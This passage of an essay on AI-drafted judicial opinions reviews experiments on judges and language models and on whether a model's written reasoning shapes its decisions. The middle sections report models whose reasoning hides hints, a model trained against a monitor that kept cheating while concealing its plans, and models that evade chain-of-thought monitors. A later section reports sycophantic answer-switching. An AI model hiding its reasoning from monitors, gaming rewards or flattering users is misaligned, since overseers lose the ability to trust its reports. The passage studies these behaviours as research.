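Liu and Li worry that the Shenzhen procedure will amplify judges' errors and biases by reinforcing their existing beliefs. They tested this in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. This is a reason to be careful with Liu's earlier finding on delegation, since reasons supplied by someone else may entrench a view only in some cases. Neither experiment involved a real litigant.

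Researchers have studied the editing itself more closely with doctors. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), Shan Chen and colleagues had six radiation oncologists answer simulated questions from cancer patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4. The median length was 34 words for the doctors' own answers, 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited versions. The edited answers were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own, so the doctors had evidently kept most of what they were given. This may have been an improvement, since the longer answers also contained more advice for the patient. But it supports Posner's point that the first draft controls the final text.

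A draft can also influence what its editor believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant set up to favour one side leaned towards that side in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The participants weren't judges, and many probably had no firm opinion beforehand. A judge who has already voted should be harder to sway, but a draft that agrees with the vote reinforces the judge's existing view.

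*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on computer tools that advise judges on pretrial detention and sentencing, and finds that they have had modest effects at most. But a judge can easily note a risk score and decide otherwise, while a judge who ignores a draft opinion has to write another one.

The largest trial of AI in courts did not settle this question. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Appeals fell slightly in districts with more exposure to JudgeGPT, and writing quality rose slightly on the researchers' measures.

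These results ease the worry about carelessness, but they can't show whether judges changed their minds less often. An appeal rate reflects what the losing side thinks of its chances, and a better-written ruling may discourage an appeal whether or not it is right. The trial also found that targeted training moved judges away from having the assistant write whole texts and towards using it to improve and summarise text. Mehmood and colleagues think these uses are more likely to leave the judge in charge.

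Researchers could test anchoring directly by giving judges a case file in which the attractive result depends on a fact that isn't in the record. Some judges would write the opinion themselves, some would edit a clerk's draft, and some would edit an AI draft. The researchers would then count how many in each group changed their vote.

### Asking for the other side

A judge can use a model to look for problems in an argument or a draft opinion. Rodriguez told Wu that before a hearing he might have AI suggest questions for a lawyer or identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. After a tentative vote, a judge could ask for the strongest opinion for the other side and for a list of every factual statement in the draft with its page in the record. In the eviction case, the list would reveal the missing testimony, and the opinion for the landlord would quote the definition of "receipt". Drafting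 two full opinions used to take too much work for almost any case, but now it takes very little.

An opposing opinion, however, gives the judge something different from a failed draft. It will be fluent too, so its existence reveals little, and the judge has to compare two competent texts. Justices face a similar task when they read a strong dissent and consider switching, which they sometimes do. Zenker and colleagues' weak results with reasons for and against are a reason not to expect too much, although none of their Swedish judges had a full opposing opinion to read.

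In open cases, such as the tenant's under a "good cause" standard, an opposing draft could be better than the traditional check, because it shows the judge how good the other opinion would have been. But the judge has to ask for it, and one who feels sure of the vote probably won't. A court could have its system attach an opposing draft to every draft it produces, although busy judges might stop reading the opposing ones.

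Another reply is that judges already delegate, so a model's draft should be compared with a clerk's, not with an opinion Posner wrote himself. This is right for judges who change little in a clerk's draft, because replacing the clerk with a model then removes only the clerk's chance to speak up. A model also has no job to lose or earlier bad advice to cover up. It could flag every weak step if the judge asked, though how far the judge could trust its account of its own reasoning is a separate question.

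The clerks could also do more useful work. Posner wanted them to spend less time drafting and more on deeper research and criticism of the judge's drafts, and they could criticise a model's draft more freely than their employer's. This helps only if the clerk criticises the draft. If the clerk asked the model for it, as seems to have happened in the chambers of Wingate and Neals, it's possible that nobody has thought hard about the case.

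Some legal scholars would say it doesn't matter who writes the opinion. When the law professor Daniel Solove suggested that an AI model is "just a law clerk", a contributor answered in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* that authorship means less in judging than in scholarship. An opinion is an official act of the court and binds later courts whichever judge signs it. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) explores the opposite possibility, that law's authority depends on human deliberation and a machine's identical text would lack it. Neither position bears directly on whether drafting catches mistakes, because an opinion can be binding even if its author never doubted it, and a judge can deliberate at length and still be wrong.

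The last reply is that judges could spend the time they save on hard cases, but so far the evidence shows them deciding more cases. In Pakistan, a district with median exposure to the assistant and the targeted training resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year (6.3 percent), and the judges did not report spending more time on legal research. Shenzhen's judges handled about 50 percent more cases each in 2025 than in 2024. Deciding more cases is a benefit in a country like Pakistan, which had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024 and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. A tenant there may gain more from a prompt ruling than from a judge who takes longer over the draft, but the hours saved have not gone to the difficult appeals where a judge might still change sides.

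## Whether a language model's written reasons shape its decision

A judge who asks a model to list the weak steps in its own draft needs to know whether the reasons in the draft affected the result. Nobody can check this directly when the author is human. It is easier to study in a model, because researchers can give it the same case hundreds of times, change one sentence of its reasoning and see whether the outcome changes.

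### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far, including what it has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model doesn't go back to change earlier tokens, so an early sentence can influence a later one but not the reverse.

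If someone gives a model the invented eviction appeal, with its strict ten-day deadline, and asks for the winner first and the reasons afterwards, the written reasons cannot have influenced the answer because they did not exist yet. Liu's decision-first judges might have worked out their reasons in their heads before entering a decision, but a model that answers at once has only what its network computed while reading the case. The instruction to give reasons can still affect the answer because it comes before it, as the advance notice did in Tetlock's 1983 experiment.

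If a language model writes its reasons first, they become part of the text from which it computes its answer. Researchers could measure the effect of requiring reasons by comparing the model's answers with and without them. In an invented example, a model names the tenant as the winner in 70 of 100 runs when it must answer immediately. When it writes reasons first, it quotes the statute's definition of "receipt" in 60 runs and names the tenant in 3 of them. It overlooks the definition in the other 40 runs and names the tenant in 36. The tenant now wins 39 runs instead of 70, and the difference of 31 measures how much writing reasons constrained the model's decisions.

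Writing the reasons first means they can affect the decision, but doesn't guarantee that they will. A model that has just read about a man in a hospital bed may already be more likely to decide for the tenant, and the reasons it writes will then favor the tenant too. Simon found something similar in people, whose view of the arguments shifted before they gave a verdict.

A third arrangement is closer to an appeal judge's work. The model drafts an opinion for a tentative outcome, reviews the draft, and then revises it or changes the outcome. The draft can influence the final answer because it comes first. But the tentative outcome also comes first and may anchor the answer, and an instruction to look for faults may prompt the model to find some.

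Many current models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer, and users often see only a summary of it. If a judge asks such a model for an opinion, the chain of thought may strongly influence the result, but the opinion is written afterwards and may only justify a result already settled.

### Planting hints and altering steps

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the faithfulness of GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 by building biases into the prompts. In one version, the models saw a set of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), and they then chose (A) more often on new questions. Across several such biases, their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and their explanations justified the wrong answers on other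 grounds. Of 426 explanations supporting a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. Spamann and Klöhn ran a similar test on judges, varying the defendant's attitude and checking whether it appeared in the written reasons.

The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered a model's chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and then asked for the answer. The effect depended heavily on the task. Having a chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

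Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content. The dots did not improve its accuracy, so for that model, at least, the benefit came from what the text contained. Most research on judges lacks this kind of comparison.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic again used planted hints, this time to test two reasoning models. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The rate was below 20 percent in many individual settings, and later papers often quote only that lower range. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), for example, gives 1 to 20 percent. The chains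 of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

If a hint changes a model's answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning left out a cause, but the rest of it may still have affected the answer. Similarly, a judge may never mention disliking a defendant and still have to give up a ruling because the record lacks a fact needed to support it.

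Altering a step tests the effect more directly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can be perfectly consistent without contributing to the answer. In the eviction case, a model might set out the facts, write that the deadline was March 11, and conclude that the tenant's answer was late. Each step follows, but the model may have drawn the conclusion straight from the facts. A researcher can check by changing the written deadline to March 13 and leaving the facts alone. The model will then treat the March 12 filing as on time only if it relies on the written step.

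*RFEval* (2026) sets two further conditions for counting reasoning as faithful. The whole output must take a consistent side, and inserting reasoning for the other side must change the later reasoning or the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) is stricter about the change. Each altered step implies a particular new answer, and the model has to switch to that answer. Without this requirement, a model could pass merely because the alteration garbled its text and made its answers worse.

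A good judge who found the wrong date, March 13, in a draft would recount the days and correct it. A model that silently did the same would look unfaithful in these tests, because its conclusion ignored the written step, although a court would prefer it to a model that followed the mistake. An answer may also survive the removal of a step only because the question was easy.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that a 2026 study by Young found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 models with downloadable weights. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. The paper also cites a test in which changing a reasoning step no longer affected the answer after about 70 to 85 percent of the chain. If a model's opinions work the same way, a mistake near the end would be unlikely to change the outcome, even if the model wrote its reasons first.

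### How training weakens the link

Developers can weaken the link between reasoning and answer by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Someone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

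China's ban on citing earlier decisions seems to work similarly, since the strong precedent influenced judges who never mentioned it. A penalty for mentioning an influence, whether from a court or a training program, mostly changes the written reasons.

Google has a policy of not training the model against the monitors that read its reasoning, according to the company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That may not be enough, because *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly designed rewards can also make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. Other concerns listed in the paper are that a model's reasoning may accidentally leak into the grading, and that training aimed at the answer may change the reasoning too, since the same model writes both.

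Training can also strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to increase the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output. In three models with deliberately damaged reasoning, the training restored most or all of a monitor's lost ability to oversee them. But a text can predict a decision without producing it, as an opinion does when a judge writes it after a firm vote. Anwar and colleagues also report an increase in reasoning that affects the output, which is closer to what a court would want.

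The newest models may depend less on writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. The model can also complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought. Deciding a short eviction appeal may well be one of those tasks, and if so, the written reasons would have little chance to change the result. Google DeepMind likewise says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative.

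Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning still affects its answers on harder tasks. By thezvi's reading of Google's report, Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but it then does worse on hard tasks. That drop would be odd if the reasoning had no influence on the answers.

### Models in the judge's seat

Legal experiments have mostly measured what models decide, but in 2026 Katz and Zamir also tested whether requiring reasons makes a difference. Their six experiments used short invented cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, and produced about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, while models told to do justice disregarded the rules. The human participants balanced law and justice.

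Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, but judges in the 2025 experiments by Katz and Zamir kept closer to the rule when they had to justify their decisions in writing. This difference might suggest that a reason requirement constrains people but has no effect on models.

That conclusion goes too far, because a model that nearly always follows the rule has almost no room to follow it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people apply the rule in 60 of 100 cases where it seems unfair and a model applies it in 97. Writing reasons could then lead people to apply it in up to 40 more cases, but the model in at most three more. This problem arises whenever one group starts near the limit.

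Lack of room explains why the models did not become stricter, but they had plenty of room to become more lenient. Writing about a man who loses his home over one day might have pushed them that way. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide, did make them somewhat less rigid. The models told to do justice started at the opposite extreme and could move almost only toward the rule. If requiring reasons made little difference there too, the models' reasons probably have little influence in cases like these.

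The requirement may also have added less than it seems. Gemini 2.5 Flash normally writes a chain of thought before it answers, so asking it to explain its answer adds a second text. GPT-4o doesn't have this built-in step, so it is a cleaner test, provided that the reasons come before the decision. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025. A newer model could depend on its reasons more, if its developers trained it to, or less, if it resembles GPT-6 Astra.

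The models' decisions depended far more on what the instructions told them to follow than on whether the instructions asked for reasons. If a court let a model propose outcomes, whoever wrote the instructions could therefore settle many hard cases in advance, and requiring reasons would do little to correct poorly chosen instructions.

GPT-4o was just as rigid in a war crimes appeal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave it the case that Spamann and Klöhn had used with federal judges, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. (Eric Posner is a law professor and the son of Judge Richard Posner.) Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, without success.

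*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, adds that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Its reasons were accurate on this point, because sympathy had not influenced it. The judges' reasons were less accurate, because they left out the defendant's attitude. But a model that drew its result straight from the precedent and then explained it would produce the same opinion, so the accuracy of GPT-4o's reasons doesn't show that writing them affected its decision.

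A follow-up with GPT-5 used the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to federal judges, who had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which covers a lecture by Eric Posner, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI made no mistakes. So again there were no mistakes that writing out reasons could have corrected. Part of the experiment used a loose standard instead of a precise rule, but the researchers could still mark those answers right or wrong, which they could not do for the tenant's "good cause".

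In the lecture, Eric Posner doubted that a model's stated reasons motivate its decisions, and said that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions. Those opinions are a biased sample because they leave out the drafts that judges abandoned, so a model trained on them has seen very few arguments that a judge gave up on halfway. Its other training may make up for this, since reasoning models learn to abandon failed attempts in mathematics and programming. But in those fields a computer can often check the answer, and there is no equivalent check for a difficult appeal.

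### Twenty models and fifteen split decisions

A model's decision can change more easily in cases that could reasonably go either way. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals in which the judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups, some using the same model with different reasoning settings, then read one argument from each side and picked a winner.

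The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge set-up. Each advocate would have won about half the time if the arguments had made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63 to over 90 percent of the time.

Reasoning settings made little difference to how easily models were persuaded. Large models without public weights were slightly less persuadable with more reasoning in five of six comparisons. Smaller models without public weights, and several models with public weights, were usually more persuadable with more reasoning. Only the difference for GPT-5-nano, a small model, was statistically significant.

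This is weak evidence about written reasons, because it often compared more reasoning with less. The lower setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5 still allowed 1,024 tokens of thinking, and the instructions only required the winner's name on the last line, so a model could write its reasons first. Suttle and Lillis noticed that the name occasionally contradicted the reasoning before it, so in those runs the reasons plainly did not determine the decision.

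They also reran the trials between the strongest and the weakest advocate with the two sides in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. No opinion would cite the order of the arguments as a reason, so if the order influences a model's decision, its opinion must be leaving something out. For the steadiest models, however, ordinary randomness may account for much of the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 11 percent of the reversed trials, but it also gave its less common answer in 8 to 11 percent of runs with no arguments to read.

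### Letting a model withdraw its draft

A more direct test would put the model in the position of an appeal judge who has voted and now must write the opinion. Researchers would give it a case file and a tentative outcome, ask it to draft the opinion, and then let it keep or withdraw that outcome. They would run the eviction case under both the strict deadline and "good cause", with the tenant as the assigned winner in half the runs and the landlord in the other half.

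A comparison group would need the same files and tentative outcomes, but would write a non-opinion of equal length, such as a neutral summary of the trial. Suppose that under the strict deadline, with the tenant as the assigned winner, the model withdraws in 60 of 100 runs after drafting and in 35 after summarising. The draft would then account for 25 withdrawals. If the numbers under "good cause" were 8 and 7, the draft would account for only one, and the model would resemble the human judge in the invented case. If the model withdrew equally often after drafting and summarising under both rules, that would suggest that drafting an opinion has no particular effect.

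The runs with the landlord as winner under the strict deadline also matter because the landlord should win them, so a model that withdraws a sound opinion there may only be responding to the hint that it is allowed to withdraw. The case would also have to be hard enough, since a strong model might see at once that the tenant filed late, and drafting would then reveal nothing new. Researchers could bury the decisive point in a long transcript, as the missing testimony about the phone call was, and use only files on which the model's immediate answer is often wrong.

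Counting withdrawals would not be enough, because a model might stand by its outcome in ways an honest judge wouldn't, by inventing testimony about the call or writing a vague sentence that avoids the question. Researchers should count these drafts separately, since they are the ones that would mislead a judge. They could then use the method of the faithfulness studies and restore a page reference for the phone call to a withdrawn draft. If the model now stood by the outcome, the missing reference had probably caused the withdrawal.

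Researchers would have to run the experiment with the chain of thought both on and off. With it on, a model might reject the assigned outcome before it started writing the opinion, which would show that reasoning affected the decision but not that drafting did.

Suttle and Lillis ran an experiment that comes close. They asked each model to decide a case without any arguments and then gave it an argument for the other side. In one version the model was given only the facts and the opposing argument. In the other it also got its own earlier decision, much as a judge remembers the tentative vote. For some of the models, the table gives the share of trials in which the model changed its answer.

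| Model and reasoning setting | Opposing argument only | With its own earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, low | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high budget | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low budget | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, low budget | 18% | 66% |

When shown its earlier decision, GPT-5.1 became harder to sway, as one would expect of a judge who has voted in front of colleagues, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 became far easier to sway. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's change to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. Such a model would often withdraw a draft when a user objected, even if nothing was wrong with it. The reasoning settings again mattered little. The version with more reasoning changed its answer less often in 19 of 30 comparisons. If reasoning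 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 19 or more about one time in ten.

These changes resemble joiner switches, because the model read an argument that another model had written. The proposed test concerns author switches, in which the model's own attempt to write the opinion fails. All 15 cases had also divided real judges, so they provide little evidence about cases where the law is definite and a failed draft is most likely to expose a mistake.
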